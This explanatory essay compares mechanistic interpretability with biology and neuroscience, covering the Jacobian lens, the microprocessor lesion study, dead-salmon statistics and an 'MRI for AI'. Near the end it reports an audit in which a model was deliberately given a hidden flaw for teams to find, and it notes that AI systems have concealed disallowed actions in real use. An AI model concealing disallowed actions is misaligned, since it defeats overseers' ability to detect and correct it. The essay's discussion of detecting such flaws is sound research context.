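The method gave the researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The paper therefore shows that certain mechanisms exist, but not how common they are. Because the method could easily miss a problem, the paper says that finding nothing wrong would justify only a very modest increase in confidence that a model is safe.

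They argue in their defence that a microscope's usefulness depends on the discoveries it makes possible. One of their discoveries came from a rhyming couplet, in which Haiku followed a first line ending in "grab it" with a second ending in "rabbit". The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before Haiku had begun the second line. They had expected it to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of that line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". They found such features in only about half the poems they examined.

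The case supports their other aim, which is to make as few assumptions as possible so that they have a chance of being surprised. A researcher who tests only prepared hypotheses might never have looked at the line break. But the approach still makes some assumptions. Simon and colleagues list four that interpretability commonly relies on: features correspond to directions, circuits occupy particular parts of a network, only a few features matter on any one input, and complex computations are made of simpler ones. A replacement model with sparse features builds in at least the third. Researchers using it may be surprised by which features are active, but it is poorly suited to showing that the network doesn't work through sparse features at all.

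Judging the tool by its discoveries is a good way to decide whether to keep using it, but it doesn't show whether a particular discovery is real. Biologists would usually check that by examining the specimen with a different instrument.

### The Jacobian lens and its revisions

In July 2026, Anthropic introduced a different instrument, the Jacobian lens, described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It turns the activations at one layer into a ranked list of words the model is disposed to produce, immediately or later. It doesn't use a replacement model. The researchers calculate how a tiny change in the activations at that layer would alter the model's final output, and average the result over a thousand prompts. The averaging is meant to separate a general disposition to say a word from effects specific to one context.

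A made-up layer with two activations shows the arithmetic. Suppose that raising the first activation by 1 adds, on average, 0.1 to the score for "Japan" and 0.3 to the score for "tav", a meaningless fragment. Raising the second adds 0.3 and 0.2. If the activations are 2 and 1, the scores are

Japan: 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.5

tav: 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.8

and the fragment comes first. Now suppose a few unreliable positions in the text had distorted the averages, and that without them the effects are 0.5 and 0.3 for "Japan" and 0.1 and 0.1 for "tav". The same activations now give "Japan" 1.3 and "tav" 0.3. Nothing in the network has changed, but the readout has.

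The J-lens gave noisy and mostly uninterpretable readouts in roughly the first third of a model's layers. Either these layers contained nothing the model could put into words, or errors built up as the calculation worked backwards from the last layer. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* tested the second explanation by changing how the calculation treats certain steps. On the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the original lens first listed "Japan" at layer 14, while the modified lens listed it at layer 2. At the word "Verona", the modified lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, where the original ranked it below 1,000th. The early layers therefore did contain content that the original lens had missed, although the smallest models tested showed no such improvement.

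In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) revised the lens again in *Circuits Updates*. They adopted the R-lens change, sorted the activations at each layer into clusters and calculated the average effects for each cluster separately. They then combined the clusters using learned weights, which mostly serve to discard those with poor readouts, and filtered out spurious words. Their J++ lens recovers the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either predecessor.

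Researchers can score a lens only on questions where they already know which word should appear, such as "Japan" for sushi, so a lens improved in this way may do no better with unexpected words. The R-lens study provides some reassurance. When the researchers removed the direction for the intermediate word from a model's activations, accuracy usually fell much further with the R-lens version of the direction than with the original. The new readouts were therefore closer to something the models used, as well as easier to read.

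Neel Nanda reviewed the original lens at Anthropic's request. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, he calls it a useful approximation but not a canonical one, and expects it to miss some concepts and report others falsely. He recommends it more for generating hypotheses than for confirming them. But he was impressed that swapping one intermediate concept for another could change a model's answer to a two-step question. He considered a rival explanation for a prompt about the capital of the country that makes champagne. The model might simply add a general "Frenchness" to "capital city" and get Paris without a separate step for France. Swapping Paris should then work about as well as swapping France, but in the middle layers, swapping France worked much better. This supports the conclusion of the Dallas experiment without relying on a replacement model.

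Another limit of the lens is that it can list only words or fragments that the model treats as single units. Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, applied it to the Chinese model Qwen, whose vocabulary has single units for whole phrases. In their preliminary results, the readout for ambiguous sentences, such as a line that might be prose or verse, included Chinese phrases meaning "what does it mean". Nanda suspects that English-language models have similar internal states that the lens cannot display because their vocabularies have no single units for them.

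### Physics or natural history

The growing collection of features, circuits and readouts resembles natural history, and some researchers would rather have laws. Simon and colleagues want a "learning mechanics" that would be the physics of deep learning, with mechanistic interpretability as the biology. This theory would predict measurable quantities from how a network is trained, without having to identify what any neuron represents.

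One of their examples concerns the learning rate, which sets how far training moves the weights at each step. Under the standard set-up, the best learning rate falls as networks get wider, so engineers can't reuse a value that suited a small network on a large one. A theory of very wide networks led to a different way of scaling the settings that keeps the best rate nearly constant. Engineers can then tune a small network, which takes less compute, and use the same rate for a large one. Interpretability has few predictions this exact, and Simon and colleagues describe the field as still largely qualitative.

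A stronger version of the view would put the search for laws first. Hendrycks and Hiscott's comparison with weather forecasting suggests this priority, and a catalogue of 30 million features adds to what needs explaining.

Lindsey and colleagues answer that interpretability is still looking for the right abstractions, and that descriptive work came before many conceptual breakthroughs in biology. Simon and colleagues, who favour cooperation, add that their mechanics would be too low-level to deal with meaning by itself. Nobody can write down an equation that distinguishes cats from dogs by their pixels, which is why people train networks to do it. Researchers also need the natural history to explain individual cases, such as why Haiku answered "Austin" or why a usually harmless model did something dangerous on one prompt, because a law about average behaviour would not explain them.

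The physicists have a better case when researchers want to know why a mechanism exists. Biologists explain an organ partly by how it evolved, and Simon and colleagues hope that a theory of training could play the same role in interpretability. The Biology paper also compares training to evolution, but its account of the Dallas prompt starts from the finished model and does not explain how training produced the step through Texas. Researchers have begun to trace how training produces simpler mechanisms, including the induction head.

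## Neuroscience: the network as a brain that can be fully recorded

Neuroscientists, like interpretability researchers, try to explain behaviour by the activity of many connected units, but they can observe much less of what they study. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Olah admits that he knows little about neuroscience and lists six reasons his own job is easier.

| Advantage | Studying a brain | Studying an image classifier |
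|---|---|---|
| Recording | Some neurons, with noise, for a limited number of stimuli | Every neuron, without noise, for millions of images |
| Wiring | A map of connections would still lack their strengths | The weights give every connection and its strength |
| Repeated neurons | About 150 million neurons in V1, an early visual area of the human brain | About 1,000 distinct neurons in InceptionV1's early layers |
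| Made-to-order stimuli | Researchers use an artificial network as a proxy for the neuron | Feature visualisation builds an image from the neuron's own response |
| Intervention | Optogenetics uses light to silence or activate neurons | Researchers can set any neuron or weight to any value |
| Shared specimen | Every brain has different neurons, and researchers soon lose access to them | Everyone can examine the same neuron in the same network |

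The figure of 1,000 neurons depends on weight-tying. InceptionV1 applies the same detector at every position in an image, so many neurons share one set of weights, and a researcher who understands one copy understands them all. The comparison somewhat overstates the difference in size, because the 1,000 are distinct neurons while the 150 million include every neuron. V1 also repeats similar detectors across the field of view, but they need not be identical, so a neuroscientist can't study one and skip the rest.

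### Language models and closed weights

Recordings of language models are still complete and free of noise, but because of superposition, single neurons are often not the units researchers want. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, the team had found at most about 3% of the concepts in Sonnet.

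A language model has another form of weight-tying, since it applies the same weights at every position in a text, but it still has an enormous number of distinct parts. Someone who spent a minute on each could get through 1,000 neurons in 17 hours, but 30 million features would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 working years. Anthropic uses AI systems to label features, which makes the job possible but adds another source of error. The wiring is also less fixed than in an image classifier. Attention heads connect different words on different prompts, so an attribution graph shows the wiring for only one prompt.

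Feature visualisation transfers worst from image models to language models. Olah valued it because the resulting image contains only what made the neuron fire more, which separates a detector of dog heads from a detector of something that tends to appear near them. The method makes many small changes to pixels, but there is no equivalent small change to a word. Researchers often infer a language feature's meaning from passages that activate it, so they can again mistake a correlation for what the feature detects. Even for images, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, visualisations can look compelling but have only a weak connection to the network's computation.

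Intervention is as easy in a language model as in an image classifier, but the results can be hard to interpret because the network's compensation for a disabled part varies with the input. Sharing a network also helps researchers less if they describe it in different terms. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that sparse autoencoders trained separately on one model can produce different individual features, although the features together cover much the same space. Two teams can refer to a neuron by its number, but they may need to share an autoencoder as well as the model to discuss the same feature.

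When an AI company keeps a model's weights private, people outside the company lose nearly all of this. They can send the model as many prompts as they can afford and read its replies, but they can't see its activations or edit its parts. They are like a psychologist who has no access to the brain. The company can also change or withdraw the model, so outsiders may not be able to keep studying the same one. They can study models with public weights, such as Llama and Qwen, but applying the results to a closed model assumes that the two work alike. Whether different models work alike is called the question of universality, and it is unsettled.

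### Tuning curves, lesions and stimulation

Interpretability researchers have borrowed several methods from neuroscience and reinvented others. To draw a tuning curve, a neuroscientist varies one property of a stimulus, such as the angle of a line, and plots how strongly a neuron responds. Interpretability researchers did much the same for InceptionV1's curve detectors, using synthetic curves. A tuning curve shows which of the tested stimuli a neuron responds to, but not what the rest of the system does with the response.

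Lesions, which interpretability researchers call ablations, remove a part and show whether a behaviour depends on it in the conditions tested. Stimulation instead increases a part's activity. In 2024 Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude, and the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This showed that the feature could make the model mention the bridge, but not how much it contributes to such mentions at its normal strength.

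*Trading places*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, warns that both kinds of intervention can produce localisation illusions, in which researchers attribute a function to the wrong part of a network. Testing parts together helps, but in the worst case the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of neurons, as does the number of possible circuits. Complete access to a network makes each test easy to run, but there can still be too many to run them all.

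### The radio and the microprocessor

Biologists had already asked whether their methods would work on a machine that people understand. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), Yuri Lazebnik, who studied cell death, imagines biologists trying to repair a broken transistor radio with about a hundred components. They buy many working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. One laboratory finds that removing a long extendable object stops the music, and names the object the Most Important Component. Another laboratory names a graphite object the Really Important Component and shows that some radios play without the extendable one. The laboratories argue until someone discovers a switch that determines which of the two the radio needs.

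The biologists might replace a part that has visibly burned. They would struggle if several adjustable parts were slightly out of tune, because those parts would look normal and have normal connections. Lazebnik thinks an engineer would succeed by using the circuit diagram, a standard, quantitative language that shows how components work together and gives their key values. The adjustable parts are especially relevant to neural networks, because training adjusts their weights.

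Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out a version of this experiment in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* on the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and, in nearly identical form, of an Atari games console. An earlier team had dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the silicon and reconstructed its wiring. This gave Jonas and Kording a simulation of 3,510 transistors in which they could record and alter everything. They treated the start-up of three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

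For the lesions, they disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether the game drew its first frame. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any of another 1,565 had no effect. A further 200 were necessary for two games and 186 for only one. The transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, so a neuroscientist who concluded that the last group contained "Donkey Kong transistors" would be wrong. If one of them helps an adder to carry a digit, and only Donkey Kong needs to carry a digit during start-up, disabling that transistor will stop only Donkey Kong, even though its function isn't specific to that game.

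The recordings were misleading in other ways. Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on as a spike, the brief electrical pulse of a neuron, and compared spike rates with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors had strong tuning curves, but the five shown in the paper had no direct role in setting brightness. Average activity across regions of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical test of which regions influence one another correctly detected the effect of the registers, which hold numbers, on the accumulator, which collects results, but missed an obvious effect in the opposite direction.

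One analysis compressed the activity of all the transistors into six patterns, some of which closely matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. These matches explained little about how the processor works. An engineering student would say that the processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and sends numbers from the registers to a unit that adds them. That unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. None of the analyses recovered this hierarchy.

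More data would not have helped, because the simulation already recorded everything. Jonas and Kording wanted experiments that isolate one computation, such as a processor repeating a single sum, and better theories of what to look for. If they had known that processors contain adders, they could have searched for one. Prediction alone is also a poor test of understanding, since the simulation reproduces the processor's behaviour without explaining how the processor works. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals. The predictions must draw on knowledge of mechanisms, because running a network already predicts its output perfectly.

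### From the chip to the network

The experiment shows that complete access and respectable methods can produce orderly, reproducible results and still miss how a system works. It doesn't show that neural networks can't be understood, or even that neuroscience methods must fail on them. Jonas and Kording urge scepticism about generalising from processors to brains. They also tested the processor only on whole games, whereas interpretability researchers can write a prompt that isolates one step, such as inferring Texas from Dallas, and then change that step.

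A processor also differs from a network in where the program is. The 6502 is general-purpose hardware, and the instructions for Donkey Kong are stored in memory outside it, so its transistors were the wrong place to look for the game. In Olah's comparison with software, a network's weights correspond to the program and its architecture to the processor. Damaging the weights is therefore more like deleting lines of Donkey Kong's code, which could well reveal something about the game. The warning about lesions still applies to parts of a network that serve many tasks. For example, an induction head may be necessary for completing a list of names without being specific to names.

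Jonas and Kording propose testing neuroscience's methods on processors and other systems that people already understand. Grace Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes trained networks instead. They resemble brains more closely than processors do, and researchers can observe and alter them completely. Nobody knows in advance how they work, which Lindsay considers a benefit, because researchers who already know the answer may steer a method towards it without noticing, and choosing test systems by hand favours the simple mechanisms people expect.

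Lindsay would test a tool when the right answer isn't known by using it to form a hypothesis about the network, then running a new experiment that could prove the hypothesis wrong. Studies of networks have already cast doubt on one widely used tool of neuroscience, the tuning of single neurons, because strong tuning predicted performance poorly and was sometimes associated with worse performance.

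Researchers can use a known system to check whether a method reports something false or misses something important, and an unknown one to test whether it can discover something nobody had thought of. Lindsay's approach depends on the quality of the follow-up experiments, however. In the small XOR network described earlier, incompatible explanations passed the same tests, so a successful prediction supports a hypothesis only to the extent that rival hypotheses predict a different result.

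### The dead salmon

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity appeared to predict the emotional situations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the study as a warning for research on neural networks.

The salmon result came from a failure to correct for multiple comparisons. A scan divides the brain into small volumes, called voxels, and the analysis tests each one. If there are 50,000 voxels and noise gives each a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing, about 50 will pass by chance, even in a dead brain. A correction makes the test stricter as the number of comparisons rises.

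The counterpart in the paper is the language model BERT with random weights instead of trained ones, so it has learned nothing. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and, without a correction, found correlations between its activations and whether a sentence was positive or negative. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict a property from a network's activations, and it did better than one would expect on an untrained network.

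A correction removes the chance correlations, but a harder problem is that a probe may succeed by using information that was already in the input, rather than anything the network computed. Random weights scramble information about the words in a sentence without erasing all of it, so even a probe trained on a network with random weights may learn that sentences containing "awful" tend to be negative.

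The paper's remedy is to run the same analysis on many random copies of the network. If there are B random copies and k of them score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

With 100 random copies, p is 1/101, or about 0.01, if none matches the trained network, and 10/101, or about 0.10, if nine do. By this test, no layer of the trained BERT reliably beat the random copies at judging sentiment, although every layer did much better than guessing. For identifying parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. In another model, Pythia-160m, the final layers passed when a probe read the latitude and longitude of places from their activations, though much of that information was already present before the first layer.

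These results concern probes, but the paper also cites a study in which sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in random networks. A readable feature is therefore weak evidence by itself that a network has learned something. Interventions provide better evidence, but they can support more than one explanation when a network contains redundant parts. Suppose two neurons carry the same answer and either is enough to produce the right output. A circuit containing only one of them reproduces the behaviour, whichever neuron it is. Preferring the smaller circuit doesn't help, because both are the same size. Silencing only the first neuron does help, because the network still produces the right output, which shows that this neuron isn't the only route.

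*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* doesn't apply its framework to exploratory work, which generates hypotheses instead of testing them. The framework is therefore compatible with the descriptive biology that Lindsey and colleagues defend, provided researchers run the controls before they claim to have found a mechanism. Several of the controls take little compute, because researchers can shuffle labels or randomise part of a model without retraining it.

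### What an "MRI for AI" could diagnose

Amodei hopes that interpretability will become an "MRI for AI", a check-up that could find tendencies to lie or seek power, flaws that let users bypass safeguards, and a model's cognitive strengths and weaknesses. Developers would find a problem, retrain the model and repeat the test, as a doctor might scan a patient, prescribe a drug and scan again. In April 2025 he bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within 5 to 10 years. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

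The comparison draws on the success of medical scans that show the structure of tissue, such as a tumour. Reading what a model is thinking is closer to functional MRI, the method of measuring brain activity that Bennett's team used on the salmon. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, critics of functional MRI have complained that it predicts behaviour without explaining function and has had little clinical relevance. Neuroscientists also warn against reverse inference, which means inferring a person's mental state from an active brain region, because the same region may be involved in many mental states. Similarly, a feature for deception might become active because a model is lying or because it is reading a novel about a liar.

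Doctors learn to interpret scans by comparing them with confirmed cases of disease. Amodei wrote in 2025 that nobody had solid evidence of deception and power-seeking by models in truly real-world scenarios, so developers lacked natural cases to compare. Anthropic tried an artificial case, in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The tools can therefore help diagnose a flaw when there is one, but a reliable scan would also need a low rate of false alarms on models without flaws. AI systems have since tried to conceal disallowed actions in real use, so investigators now have natural cases as well.

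A clean result would be harder to trust, because if researchers can see only a few per cent of a model's concepts, a dangerous one could easily be among the rest. For the near future, the comparison fits best when investigators already suspect a particular problem and know which signs would confirm it.

### Inferences the two fields share

Hu and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers can take lessons as well as methods from neuroscience, because neuroscientists have already made many of the same mistakes in reasoning. They start from the premise that every result depends partly on how researchers measured it, and propose five principles for inferring mechanisms from measurements.

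1. **Treat the unit of explanation as a hypothesis.** Researchers could still read information about a task from activity in the prefrontal cortex after excluding the neurons that individually responded to it. The relevant unit may therefore be a population of neurons, in a brain or in a network.
2. **Distinguish information that is present from information the system uses.** Many visual areas of the brain contain information about what kind of object a person sees, but only some of them predict how the person will categorise it. Language models also encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't require.
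3. **Distinguish whether a part matters from what it does.** Temporarily silencing one brain region in a zebra finch stops its song at once, yet a bird with permanent damage there recovers. The sudden silencing disrupts other circuits, so its effect does not isolate the region's own function.
4. **Work out how the parts depend on one another.** Before a mouse moves, both halves of its brain show preparatory activity. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, it did not recover before the waiting period ended. Each half can therefore sustain the preparation and help to restore the other.
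5. **Look for what stays the same, then reconsider the unit.** Some circuits in language models keep the same algorithm during training and across model sizes while the components that carry it out change. The algorithm may then be a better unit of explanation than any component.

These principles would have prevented the "Donkey Kong transistor" error, which is to treat a part needed to run one game as a part whose function is to run that game. They don't set a standard for how much evidence each step needs, but the statistical tests in the salmon paper provide part of one.

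Olah made the case for cooperation to neuroscientists in a video keynote at Cosyne 2026, a computational neuroscience conference in Lisbon. He asked the organisers not to post the talk, but *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026) describes it from a neuroscientist's notes. Olah argued that brains and language models both have neurons, and that language models are easier to study, so people who can't understand language models probably can't understand brains either. In 2021 he had counted avoiding the moral problems of animal research as a bonus of his work, but in Lisbon his worries included the possibility that AI itself deserves moral consideration.

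The talk doesn't seem to have gone over well, and the audience applauded an openly antagonistic question. The attendee accepted both of Olah's technical points but thought he had misjudged his listeners. Many researchers who wanted to study intelligence in general had already left for AI, where there is much more money. Those who remained mostly wanted to understand animals and brains. The attendee was "probably still more interested in worm intelligence than the superhuman variety" and was exasperated by Olah's claim that people had "two to three years" to influence AI.

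For neuroscientists with those interests, a language model is useful only if it helps to explain a brain. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Toneva (2026) thinks it can, if researchers first find out how the model works and then adjust it to match brain recordings more closely. One of Toneva's own cases shows why the first step matters. Language models trained only on text could predict activity in the auditory cortex, the part of the brain that processes sound, although they had never received sound as input. They did so by tracking the number of letters in each word, since longer written words usually have more sounds. When the researchers disrupted the models' information about word length, the models could no longer predict auditory cortex activity. The researchers caught the error only because neuroscientists already understood that part of the brain fairly well.
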